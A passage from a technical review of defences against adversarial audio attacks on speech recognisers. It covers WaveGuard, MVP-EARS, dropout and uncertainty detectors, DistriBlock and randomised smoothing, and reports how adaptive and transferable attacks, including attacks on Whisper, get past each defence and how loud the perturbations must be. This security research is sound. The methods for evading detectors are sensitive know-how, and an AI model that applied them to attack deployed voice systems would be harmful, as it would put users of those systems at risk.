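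The thresholds were high, between 0.26 and 0.48. With resampling, almost half of the characters had to differ before WaveGuard raised an alarm. This works when the attacker's phrase has nothing in common with the spoken sentence, as in these tests, but it could easily miss attacks that change only a word or two.

WaveGuard runs the recogniser twice, and each pass takes 2.5 seconds with DeepSpeech or 4.21 seconds with Lingvo. If the passes run in parallel, mel inversion increases the total time with DeepSpeech to 3.1 seconds, and linear prediction increases it to 3.3. These two transformations, which rebuild the speech, are the slowest, but each takes less time than another pass through the recogniser.

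### The adaptive white-box test

Hussain and colleagues then attacked WaveGuard with complete knowledge of it. They searched for a perturbation δ that would make both the recording and its copy transcribe as the target phrase τ, by making this sum small:

loss(x + δ, τ) + loss(g(x + δ), τ)

No sample could change by more than a bound that started at 500 on the 16-bit scale. The search ran for 5,000 steps. Each time both transcripts matched the target exactly, the program lowered the bound by a fifth to look for a quieter perturbation.

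The search needs a gradient through the transformation g. For quantisation and filtering, it was enough to pretend that g returns its input unchanged. This failed for linear prediction, where WaveGuard caught every recording even with a bound of 16,000, which made the perturbation louder than the speech. Hussain and colleagues took this to mean that the attack was too weak, and wrote differentiable versions of resampling, mel inversion and linear prediction. For linear prediction, they also fixed the random noise that replaces the source signal, so the attacker knew it exactly.

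| Transformation | Bound | Loudness of perturbation | Recording gives target phrase | Copy gives target phrase | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Quantisation | 500 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 | 50% |
| Resampling | 500 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 | 50% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 | 95.5% |
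| Linear prediction | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 | 84% |
| Linear prediction | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 | 50% |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 | 50% |

Filtering, quantisation and resampling failed outright. Their AUCs are below 0.5, so adversarial recordings matched their copies better than ordinary speech did. To defeat filtering, the attacker needed only about 1 decibel more distortion than in an attack on the undefended recogniser, roughly the same increase that broke the temporal dependency check. Quantisation required about 9 decibels more and resampling about 13.

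Mel inversion and linear prediction did much better. To break them completely, the attacker needed perturbations 30 and 29 decibels louder than without a defence, or about 30 and 27 times the amplitude. The perturbation's peak is then between a seventh and a sixth of the speech's. Hussain and colleagues compare these levels with −31 decibels, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, and conclude that listeners would hear the perturbation. That seems right for a voice in a quiet room, but people might notice noise that loud less in a busy street or under music.

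The AUCs at the lower bounds overstate how well the two transformations protected against attacks. The thresholds were unchanged and had raised no false alarms on the same ordinary recordings, so nearly all of the errors must be missed attacks. Linear prediction's accuracy of 86% at the bound of 500, where the perturbation is close to the background noise of a quiet room, therefore means that WaveGuard missed about 28 of 100 adversarial recordings. At the bound of 1,000, it missed about 55. With mel inversion, it missed about 9 and 32. Not every missed recording produced the exact target phrase, but most came close. At the bound of 500, the transcripts differed from the target by an average of 11% of characters for mel inversion and 6% for linear prediction. An attacker can discard the failures and play only a recording that works, so a detector that misses a quarter of adversarial recordings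 gives limited protection.

The search was also stricter than necessary, because it lowered the bound only when both transcripts matched the target exactly, whereas WaveGuard accepts any pair whose difference is below the threshold. With linear prediction at the bound of 1,000, the copy's transcript never matched the target exactly, but it differed by only 0.29 on average, and the threshold was 0.38. An attacker who aimed just below the threshold could probably succeed with a quieter perturbation. The loudness figures for breaking mel inversion and linear prediction are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

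Another test confirms that the attacker has to know the transformation. Hussain and colleagues amplified perturbations made for the undefended recogniser, up to −5 decibels, and mel inversion and linear prediction still had AUCs of 0.99. Making a perturbation louder is not enough to get it through these transformations, because nothing in the louder version makes the transformed copy transcribe as the attacker's phrase.

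### Whether transcripts are harder to control than image labels

Adaptive attackers had already broken most image-recognition defences that transform the input. Hussain and colleagues argue that such defences are harder to break in speech recognition, because the attack has to keep a whole sequence of letters the same before and after the transformation, rather than one label, and it can fail at any letter. In a network like DeepSpeech, each letter also depends on the sound in other frames.

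The argument is plausible, and the amplified perturbations give it some support. Recordings with these perturbations were still transcribed as the target phrase, while the transcripts of the transformed copies still differed from that phrase by 80% to 92%. According to Hussain and colleagues, attacks on undefended image classifiers do carry over to defended ones.

But the results of the adaptive test don't fit the argument well. All five transformations required the attacker to control the same phrases twice, so if transcript length were the main obstacle, all five should have been hard to break. Instead, the extra loudness needed ranged from 1 decibel for filtering to 30 for mel inversion. The information a transformation discards matters much more than transcript length. Filtering keeps most of the waveform, so a perturbation can stay in the part that remains. Mel inversion and linear prediction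 keep only a rough description of the speech, and the attacker has to change that description. The attack that broke the temporal dependency check supports this, since it also had to control two transcripts and needed hardly any extra loudness.

A direct test would compare short target phrases with long ones. The four phrases in the experiment ranged from "hey google" to a 40-character phrase, but Hussain and colleagues report only the combined results. The argument also applies only to targeted attacks. An attacker who just wants a wrong transcript doesn't have to preserve a particular sequence of letters, only to cause similar mistakes in the recording and the copy.

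### Later attacks and newer recognisers

Most later tests of WaveGuard used attacks that were not designed to evade it, which makes their success more worrying. Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, designed untargeted attacks based on frequency masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Their program finds the components of a recording that listeners cannot hear and either raises them to the edge of audibility or deletes them. It uses no gradients, and the fastest version takes 2.5 seconds per recording. WaveGuard's AUC against four versions of the attack was between 0.52 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Against the Kenansville attack, which deletes weak frequencies, its AUC was 0.65.

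More surprisingly, Wu and Rajan measured an AUC of only 0.67 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, where Hussain and colleagues had measured 0.99 to 1.00. Both groups used DeepSpeech and Common Voice recordings, but they chose different target phrases, which probably explains the gap. Hussain and colleagues used phrases unrelated to the speech. To compare the attacks fairly, Wu and Rajan used as targets the wrong transcripts that their own attacks had produced, which still shared more than half of their words with the originals. If the altered copy restores the true sentence, its transcript then differs only moderately from that of the attacked recording, and the two transcripts of an ordinary recording can differ by a similar amount.

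Detectors of this kind are also less reliable against attacks built to survive playback through a loudspeaker. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) compared several detectors, including one that adds artificial reverberation to the recording. All except the temporal dependency check separated digital attacks from ordinary speech without error, but they did much worse against over-the-air attacks, which already have to withstand echoes and noise. Perturbations trained on several recognisers at once are also robust. The examples in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* kept a success rate above 95% after resampling at 10,000 to 14,000 samples a second, though WaveGuard's setting of 6,000 is considerably harsher.

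The most informative recent test is on Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI that many products use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, used WaveGuard to clean the sound before transcription, not as a detector, and measured the word error rate of the result. Their attackers had the weights of the undefended Whisper-small model but did not prepare for any defence. These are the error rates on English recordings:

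| Attack | Without a defence | With WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Universal segment that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 7.6% |
| Basic gradient attack | 61.1% | 15.5% |
| Gradient attack designed to transfer between models | 78.8% | 55.4% |
| Attack through speech features | 75.4% | 57.0% |

WaveGuard almost completely undid the effect of the universal segment, a short burst of sound placed before the speech. It also removed most of the effect of the basic gradient attack, but did much worse against the two strongest attacks. Cleaning ordinary speech added 2 percentage points to the error rate, an increase that WaveGuard avoids when it only detects attacks.

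Liao and colleagues devised the attack through speech features. They pass the recording through a network that converts speech into internal features, change those features slightly, and use a second network to generate new speech from them, instead of adding noise to the waveform. The perturbation then becomes part of how the words sound. Mel inversion and linear prediction are designed to preserve how words sound, so it makes sense that they remove so little of the perturbation. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and adversarial recordings to be indistinguishable, and people transcribed the adversarial ones with a word error rate of only 5.5%.

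On Mandarin recordings, WaveGuard reduced the character error rate from this attack only from 72.3% to 70.3%. On English recordings, it still did better than the seven other defences compared, which left error rates between 67% and 79%. Liao and colleagues did not measure WaveGuard's performance as a detector, and it can't be inferred from these error rates, because two bad transcripts may contain different errors, which a consistency check could detect.

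Researchers still use the transformations as a baseline for models that do more than transcribe. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies quantisation, resampling and linear prediction to protect systems that detect synthetic voices. Chen and colleagues tried the same three transformations and filtering on audio language models, where their AUCs stayed below 0.6. Neither comparison includes mel inversion, which Hussain and colleagues recommend for products with human users because it caught the most adaptive attacks at very low false-alarm rates.

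## Comparing several recognisers, or several random versions of one

Unlike WaveGuard, which alters the recording, some defences give the same recording to several recognisers, or repeatedly to one recogniser that changes slightly at random on each pass. An attacker usually computes a perturbation from the weights of one model, so it may not work on another. In 2018 it was almost safe to assume that it wouldn't, but by 2024 an attack had made that assumption unsafe for short voice commands.

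### MVP-EARS

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, borrowed a technique from airliner software in which several teams write the same program independently and a disagreement between the programs reveals a fault. Their detector, MVP-EARS, treats speech recognisers as the independently written programs.

The main recogniser, which controls the device, and one or more auxiliary recognisers transcribe the recording in parallel. The detector converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that words that sound alike count as similar. It then scores how similar each auxiliary transcript is to the main one, from 0 to 1, and a classifier uses these scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial.

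The main recogniser in the tests was DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and the auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, a perturbation made DeepSpeech 0.1.0 transcribe "I wish you wouldn't" as "a sight for sore eyes". Google and Amazon returned the correct sentence, and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 returned "I wish you live".

Zeng and colleagues used 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced 1,800 of the adversarial recordings, and a black-box attack that could hide only two words produced the other 600. With all three auxiliaries, detection accuracy was 99.88%, which works out to one false alarm and five missed attacks. A single auxiliary gave between 98.9% and 99.7%, and even DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which is very similar to the main recogniser, reached 99.56%. The auxiliary has to transcribe ordinary speech accurately.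 With Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that made too many mistakes, detection accuracy fell below 80%.

Running the second version of DeepSpeech in parallel added only 0.065 seconds to an average of 8.8 seconds, although it roughly doubled the computation. Amazon's online service took much longer to reply.

In a further test, Zeng and colleagues mixed 118 speech recordings with noise about twice as strong as the speech, called the results untargeted attacks, and detected over 90% of them. This result counts against the detector more than for it, because a person talking in a very loud room would produce much the same recording, so these detections could equally be false alarms.

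### Preparing MVP-EARS for attacks that transfer

Zeng and colleagues tried to use the methods of the time to make perturbations that would fool two recognisers, but failed. When they changed a single setting in Kaldi, perturbations made for it stopped working. They still expected someone to succeed eventually and wanted to train the detector in advance.

They could do this without any such recordings, because the classifier receives only similarity scores. If an attack fools both the main recogniser and Google's, the two transcripts will match about as well as they do for ordinary speech. So they simulated the attack by drawing the Google score at random from the ordinary recordings and the other two scores from the adversarial ones.

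A classifier trained only on the real attacks caught 99.8% of simulated attacks that fooled one auxiliary, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on attacks that fooled one pair of auxiliaries did not reliably help with another pair. For example, a classifier trained on attacks that fooled Google and Amazon caught only 10% of those that fooled Google and DeepSpeech 0.1.1. Training on all three pairs raised accuracy to 97.22%.

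This preparation raised the false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 3.47%, or from about 400 to about 35,000 false alarms per million ordinary commands. The simulation assumes that at least one auxiliary recogniser always resists the attack. If an attack fools every recogniser, the scores look like those of ordinary speech, and training on scores will not help. The detector will also miss a command that closely resembles the sentence actually spoken.

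### Random dropout in one recogniser

Running several commercial recognisers is awkward, but dropout can produce random variants of a single one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, left it on and ran DeepSpeech 50 times on each recording. Unlike voting over noisy copies, this randomises the network instead of the sound.

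The detector finds the transcript with the smallest average edit distance to the other 49 and measures how far each of the 50 is from it. For ordinary speech, most distances should be small. If the perturbation works in only some of the random networks, the distances spread out. A classifier receives four numbers that summarise the distribution of these distances.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the dropout rate, the share of units switched off. At 5%, the rate DeepSpeech's developers used in training, the detector was only 76.7% accurate against Carlini and Wagner's attack. At 10%, it was 96.5% accurate against that attack and 92% accurate against one that hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds.

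Jayashankar and colleagues also designed an attack to survive dropout, by requiring it to produce the target phrase both with and without dropout. Detection accuracy fell to 88.5%, but the AUC was higher for this adaptive attack (0.95) than for the standard one (0.92), so it is hard to say how much the adaptation helped.

The attack in this test was also weaker than it needed to be. Jayashankar and colleagues trained it at a dropout rate of 5% but ran the detector at 10%. They chose these rates because attacks trained at higher rates rarely produced the target phrase, and they judged success at 10% nearly impossible. But they don't report using expectation over transformation or testing without a loudness limit. The attacks at higher rates may have failed because the search for them was inadequate, as happened in the original tests of the temporal dependency check.

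Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) raised another objection in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*: DeepSpeech is a relatively simple model, and naive dropout is known to harm recognisers that generate text one token at a time, as many current ones do.

Small variations of one model may be too similar to protect against an attack. Liao and colleagues tested a vote among predictions made at different numerical precisions, a change that hardly affects ordinary transcription. On Whisper-small, against attackers who had not prepared for the vote, it lowered the word error rate from 61% to 46% under a basic gradient attack, but only from 78.8% to 78.3% under the strongest gradient attack.

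### Uncertainty without repeated queries

If an attack makes a recogniser unsure, a single pass might reveal the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) compared one ordinary network with three methods that make several predictions: dropout, a set of five separately trained networks, and a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws new values on every pass.

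Their main measure was entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), where p(i) is the probability that the model gives option i. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. It needs only one set of probabilities, so it also works for the ordinary network. Variance and mutual information measure how much the repeated predictions differ.

The recogniser was a small one for spoken digits. These are the AUCs for 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial recordings:

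| Network | Passes | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.989 | – | – |
| Five separate networks | 5 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.455 |
| Dropout | 100 | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.637 |
| Bayesian | 5 | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.667 |

One pass through the ordinary network did as well as 100 passes with dropout. Disagreement between passes was a poor signal except among the separately trained networks, which are also the most independent of one another. These results count against the idea that repeated queries provide the evidence, but they don't settle the question. Jayashankar and colleagues compared whole transcripts instead of probabilities, and in preliminary tests on DeepSpeech their method had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.81 for one based on entropy.

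The attackers of the digit recogniser did not try to keep the entropy low, so the table does not show how well the detector withstands adaptive attacks. They did attack the random networks directly, and found that averaging gradients over several draws weakened the attack, although averaging usually strengthens attacks on image classifiers. Däubener and colleagues suggest that the recogniser's final stage, which favours consistent sequences, causes the difference.

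Akinwande and colleagues also proposed a single-pass method, which looks for the group of internal network units whose activity is most unusual compared with clean speech. On the best layer of each network, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.98 for DeepSpeech but only 0.755 for the more complex Lingvo. On some layers, the method did worse than guessing.

### DistriBlock

DistriBlock extends the single-pass approach to full-sized recognisers. Pizarro and colleagues calculate six properties of the token probabilities at each step of the output, including their entropy, median and how much they change from one step to the next. They condense each property into a score for the whole recording. The simplest detector learns the normal range of one score from ordinary speech and flags recordings with unlikely scores, so it needs no adversarial examples for training.

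The median token probability, averaged over the recording, worked well as a detection score. A confident recogniser gives nearly all the probability to one token, which leaves the median close to zero. Across seven recognisers, the score had an average AUC of 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack on clean speech, and 0.97 when the ordinary recordings were noisy. The check took about 20 milliseconds and needed no extra pass through the recogniser. Untargeted attacks were harder to detect, with average AUCs of 0.87 for a gradient attack, 0.90 for Kenansville and 0.60 for an attack that evolves its perturbation by trial and error.

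Pizarro and colleagues then attacked their own detectors by adding a penalty for scores that differed from those of ordinary speech. Average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the version, where guessing gives 50%. The perturbation's peak rose on average from 43 decibels below that of the speech to 13 decibels below, or between a fifth and a quarter of the speech's amplitude. This 30-decibel increase is about as much as WaveGuard's best transformation required.

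Quieter attack settings mostly failed to fool DistriBlock, but a better search might succeed with less noise. The attack ran for only 1,000 steps and kept the penalty's weight fixed.

Because of the extra noise, Pizarro and colleagues also tried filtering the recording to remove background noise and comparing the transcripts before and after, much as WaveGuard does. This distinguished the adaptive attacks from ordinary speech with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%. However, the attacker had prepared for DistriBlock, not the filter, and an attacker who prepared for WaveGuard's filter needed only about 1 decibel more noise. Nobody has shown that DistriBlock and the filter together would withstand an attack designed against both. Adding the filter also requires another pass through the recogniser, so it loses DistriBlock's main advantage.

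### Whether attacks now carry over between recognisers

The early evidence favoured MVP-EARS. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, found that most attack papers had not tested transfer, and that those that had were largely unable to achieve it. Däubener and colleagues nevertheless doubted that comparing recognisers would be reliable. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggested that transfer may depend more on the robustness of the perturbation than on the similarity of the models. If so, poor transfer has the same cause as fragility under noise, since a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary in one model is unlikely to cross it in another.

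In 2024, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* tested MVP-EARS directly, running its transferable recordings against versions with two, three and four recognisers. All ten commands got through in every configuration on all four commercial services, by the same generous count as in the test of the temporal dependency check. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had supplied most of the examples in the original evaluation, produced none of the ten commands on these services. The assumption therefore held for the attacks of 2018, but MVP-EARS failed against the newer transferable recordings.

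The perturbation in these recordings was audible, with an average amplitude about a twelfth that of the music carrying it. Of 38 listeners using a laptop's speakers, 72% described the recordings as noisy and 15% noticed speech in the background. Even after a second hearing, they could make out only 4% of the commands, or 23% with headphones.

Most of the newer evidence concerns untargeted attacks. Under such an attack, two recognisers can both be wrong and still disagree, and a consistency check would then flag the audio. A vote would do worse because it needs enough of the recognisers to be right.

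The clearest danger in comparing recognisers is that they may derive from the same model. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked such models using only the public originals. Across four recognisers and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, with perturbations at least 27 decibels below the speech. Up to 1,000 hours of further training did not remove the weakness. So two products from different companies may be poor checks on each other if both were built from the same version of Whisper.

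Nafez and colleagues reduced the error rate to 27.8% by including such attacks in further training. When attackers trained their own copy of the protected model and attacked that instead, error rates in Polish and Portuguese were between 37% and 49%.

Transfer between unrelated designs is less consistent. Liao and colleagues' attack through speech features, made on Whisper-small, gave word error rates of 53% on Whisper-large and about 40% on HuBERT and wav2vec2, two recognisers that predict letters frame by frame. Most of the ordinary waveform attacks they tried transferred poorly to those two. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) also reports better transfer across three modern recognisers when attacks use features from general speech models. Both results suggest that attacks transfer better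 when they change what recognisers have in common.

Some attacks still fail to transfer between models. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations transferred between wav2vec2 and HuBERT, raising the word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no useful effect on Whisper. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested models that remove noise from speech and found that inaudible attacks did not transfer even between three versions of the same model. An attack trained on two of the versions only slightly worsened the speech quality from the third. An auxiliary recogniser with a different design and no shared ancestor can therefore stop some attacks, particularly those quiet enough to escape notice.

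## Randomised smoothing, which adds noise many times and votes on the words

Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of the recording, runs the same recogniser on each and returns the most common output. The dropout detector instead varied the recogniser and left the recording unchanged. Smoothing is meant to recover the correct output despite an attack, whereas a consistency check only flags a possible attack.

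For systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee against every perturbation below a certain size, which no other defence described so far offers. For whole sentences, the guarantee covers only extremely quiet perturbations and takes too much computation to be practical. Smoothing still forces attackers to use louder perturbations, but it makes the system somewhat less accurate.

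### The guarantee for classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked with image classifiers, which give each picture one label. They replace a classifier f with a smoothed version g:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

Here ε is Gaussian noise, an independent random amount added to every pixel of an image or every sample of a recording. Its standard deviation σ sets how strong the noise is.

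Suppose f gives the label A to a share p of all noisy copies of x, and p is more than one half. Then g still answers A after any perturbation whose size is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each sample. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. So the guaranteed radius R grows with the strength of the noise and with the classifier's reliability under that noise. But stronger noise also makes mistakes more likely, which reduces that reliability.

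The proof works by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. The attacker moves the whole cloud and succeeds once fewer than half of the copies are labelled A. Of all the classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud as A, the easiest to fool has a flat border at right angles to the attacker's movement, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If the attacker moves the cloud by less than that, its centre stays on A's side of the border, so more than half of the copies are still labelled A, and the same is true for every other classifier with the same p.

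This argument assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. It also doesn't depend on how good the evaluator's attack was, which was the weak point in several earlier tests. Cohen and colleagues proved that knowing p alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. A prediction needs few copies, and with 100 it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certifying a radius takes many more. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 110 seconds per image to keep the chance of a wrong certificate below 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sample size limits the certified radius to about 4σ.

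With the best setting for a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier labelled 49% of the images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A perturbation of that size could change a single pixel by half its range, or many pixels by much less. An attacker can also cause frequent refusals, because the classifier declines to answer when no label is clearly ahead, and a perturbation slightly smaller than R can produce near ties.

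### A hundred copies, a hundred transcripts

Voting on whole transcripts works only if some of the noisy copies produce the same one. Image labels come from a fixed list, but a transcript can be any sequence of words, and noise tends to change a word or two in each copy. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, each with one vote, even with their most stable recognisers and noise 15 decibels below the speech. They estimate that finding the most probable transcript would take thousands of passes.

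They tested this on DeepSpeech2, a successor to the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked. Its word error rate on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings was 9.7%. Adding noise with σ = 0.01, on a scale where the largest possible amplitude is 1, raised that to 27%. Voting on whole-sentence transcripts of 100 noisy copies also gave 27%, no better than using a single noisy copy.

Averaging the letter probabilities across the copies before decoding was only slightly better, at 25%. Averaging is also riskier under attack. A perturbation can make the recogniser extremely confident on a few copies, and those would dominate the average, whereas in a vote each copy counts once.

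### Cleaning, retraining and a vote on each word

Olivier and Raj's solution is to vote on individual words. They use ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the transcripts of several different recognisers. Here all the transcripts come from one recogniser, run on 16 noisy copies:

1. ROVER takes the first transcript as a base.
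2. It lines up each further transcript with the base, using as few insertions, deletions and substitutions as possible. The time at which each word was spoken helps it match the right words.
3. At each position, it picks the word that occurs most often. It can also pick no word at all, if most transcripts have a gap there.

In an invented example, three noisy copies of a recording are transcribed as "turn on a light", "turn in the light" and "burn on the light". No two transcripts agree, so a vote on whole sentences has no winner. Voting on each word gives "turn on the light", which matches none of the three transcripts.

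The vote lowered DeepSpeech2's error rate at σ = 0.01 from 27% to 20%. Using 32 copies instead of 16 brought no further gain, and ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, so using more than 50 is impractical. A graphics card can usually process 16 copies at once, which keeps the wait short.

An error rate of 20% is too high for most uses, so the recogniser also needs help handling the noise. Olivier and Raj first tried what they call the trained defence, which trains the recogniser for one more pass through the data, with noise added. Their off-the-shelf defence leaves the recogniser unchanged and cleans each noisy copy with a classical filter, which estimates how far the speech stands out from the noise. A neural network for cleaning speech did worse than this filter, probably because its developers had trained it on everyday background noise. Later defences use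 diffusion models to clean the copies.

With the vote, the trained defence had an error rate of 9% at σ = 0.01 and 12% at σ = 0.02, close to the original 9.7%. The off-the-shelf defence had error rates of 14% and 26% at the same two noise levels. It worked better on a more modern Transformer recogniser, where the error rate rose from 5.7% to 8.1% at σ = 0.01 and 15% at σ = 0.02.

In one passage, the paper gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2, ten times the values in its results. The smaller values must be right, because the same passage puts the speech 10 to 14 decibels above the noise at the lower level. For speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05, noise of 0.01 is 14 decibels weaker, but noise of 0.1 would have twice the amplitude of the speech.

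### Results against adaptive attackers

Olivier and Raj attacked these defences on the first 100 recordings of LibriSpeech's test set. Their white-box attacks averaged gradients over the noise and used a smooth approximation of the filter. The untargeted attack ran for 50 steps under a fixed limit on loudness. For the targeted attack, they used Carlini and Wagner's method with three target phrases of different lengths and no loudness limit.

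The table shows the complete defences and versions with parts removed. The first three columns of figures are word error rates, and the last is the signal-to-noise ratio that the targeted attack reached.

| Defence | Ordinary speech | Untargeted attack, 35 dB | Untargeted attack, 25 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
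| Retraining only, σ = 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 82% | 19 dB |
| Noise only, σ = 0.01 | 34% | 58% | 84% | 15 dB |
| Noise and retraining, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 57% | 14 dB |
| The same with voting | 9% | 31% | 59% | 14 dB |
| Noise and retraining, σ = 0.02 | 19% | 35% | 64% | 8 dB |
| The same with voting | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |
| Noise and filter, σ = 0.01 | 23% | 35% | 60% | 10 dB |
| The same with voting | 20% | 34% | 60% | 10 dB |

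The trained defence forced the targeted attacker from 27 decibels to 14 at the lower noise level and to 8 at the higher one. That is an increase of 13 and 19 decibels, or between four and five times the amplitude and about nine times. Olivier and Raj consider perturbations above 20 to 25 decibels hard to hear, so by their standard the defence turned a barely noticeable attack into an obvious one. The cost was a rise in the error rate on ordinary speech from 8% to 11% and 14%. (The 11% comes from their main comparison. The table above uses their test of the separate parts, which gives 9% for the same defence.)

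Voting contributed almost nothing to this protection, which came from the noise and from retraining the recogniser to handle it. With retraining, voting lowered the error rate on ordinary speech by 2 points at σ = 0.01 and 5 points at σ = 0.02, undoing part of the damage from the noise, but the targeted attack needed exactly the same loudness with and without the vote. Under untargeted attack, voting changed the error rate by no more than 4 points, sometimes for the worse. Anyone who can tolerate a slightly higher error rate on ordinary speech could run the recogniser once instead of 16 times and be about as safe.

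Against targeted attacks, trained smoothing at the lower noise level gained only 2 decibels over MP3 compression, which pushed the attacker to 16 decibels. Compression is fixed, takes one pass and hardly affects accuracy. Against untargeted attacks, however, smoothing did much better than compression.

Even there, about 60% of words were still wrong at 25 decibels. At 35 decibels, where the perturbation's amplitude is less than a fiftieth of the speech's, the trained defence got about 30% wrong. In Olivier and Raj's tests, their strongest defence was robust to targeted attacks that use inaudible noise. They conclude that it is robust to all attacks that use such noise, but a recogniser that gets 30% of words wrong under an inaudible perturbation is not robust in the ordinary sense.

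The attacks seem to have been sound, though they may not have been the strongest possible. At 10 decibels, the untargeted attack reached an error rate of 100% on every defence, as it should when the attacker can be that loud. Averaging gradients over the noise helped the attack only a little, raising the error rate on the defence at σ = 0.02 from 29% to 34% at 35 decibels and from 66% to 70% at 20 decibels.

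### A certificate for transcripts

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires a fixed set of labels, so Olivier and Raj sorted transcripts into two classes, those close to a reference sentence s and those that aren't. A transcript is close if its word error rate against s is below a chosen threshold k. In practice, s would be the ROVER vote's result on the recording that the system received.

If a noisy copy of the recording gives a transcript close to s with probability p, and p is more than one half, then for every perturbation smaller than

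R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

a noisy copy of the perturbed recording still gives a transcript close to s more than half of the time.

The certificate covers only very quiet perturbations. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, R is 0.02 × 1.28, or about 0.026. A five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second contains 80,000 samples. If its average amplitude is 0.05, its size, measured the same way as the perturbation's, is 0.05 × √80,000, or about 14.1. The certificate therefore covers perturbations at least 20 log₁₀(14.1 / 0.026), or about 55, decibels below the speech. The targeted attack on the undefended recogniser needed a perturbation 28 decibels louder than this limit. Even if p were high enough to reach the limit for 100,000 copies, the certificate would cover only perturbations at least about 45 decibels below the speech.

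This is because the attacker can put the whole perturbation into one direction, while the noise spreads over 80,000. In this example the noise as a whole has a size of about 5.7, more than 200 times R. But only the noise along the attacker's chosen direction counts in the proof, and its standard deviation is σ however long the recording is. If p stays the same, longer recordings weaken the guarantee relative to the speech, because the speech grows in size and R doesn't. Each doubling of the length lowers R by 3 decibels relative to the speech.

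The guarantee also covers only the transcript of a single noisy copy, so it does not directly bound what ROVER would return. It permits any change smaller than k. With k at 0.3, it would not rule out swapping "on" for "off" in a four-word command. If the recogniser misheard the original recording, the guarantee limits only how far the output can move from that incorrect transcript.

Useful certificates also take tens of thousands of passes per sentence, more than Olivier and Raj could run in a reasonable time. At a tenth of a second each, 10,000 passes in sequence would take about 17 minutes. Olivier and Raj proved that certifying a transcript is possible but reported no certified radii for real recordings.

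### Other recognisers and longer attacks

The protection also depends on the recogniser and on how hard the attacker searches. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested smoothing with a single noisy copy and no vote in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*. They attacked DeepSpeech2 and a Transformer built with the Espresso toolkit, with σ = 0.01 and training on noisy speech.

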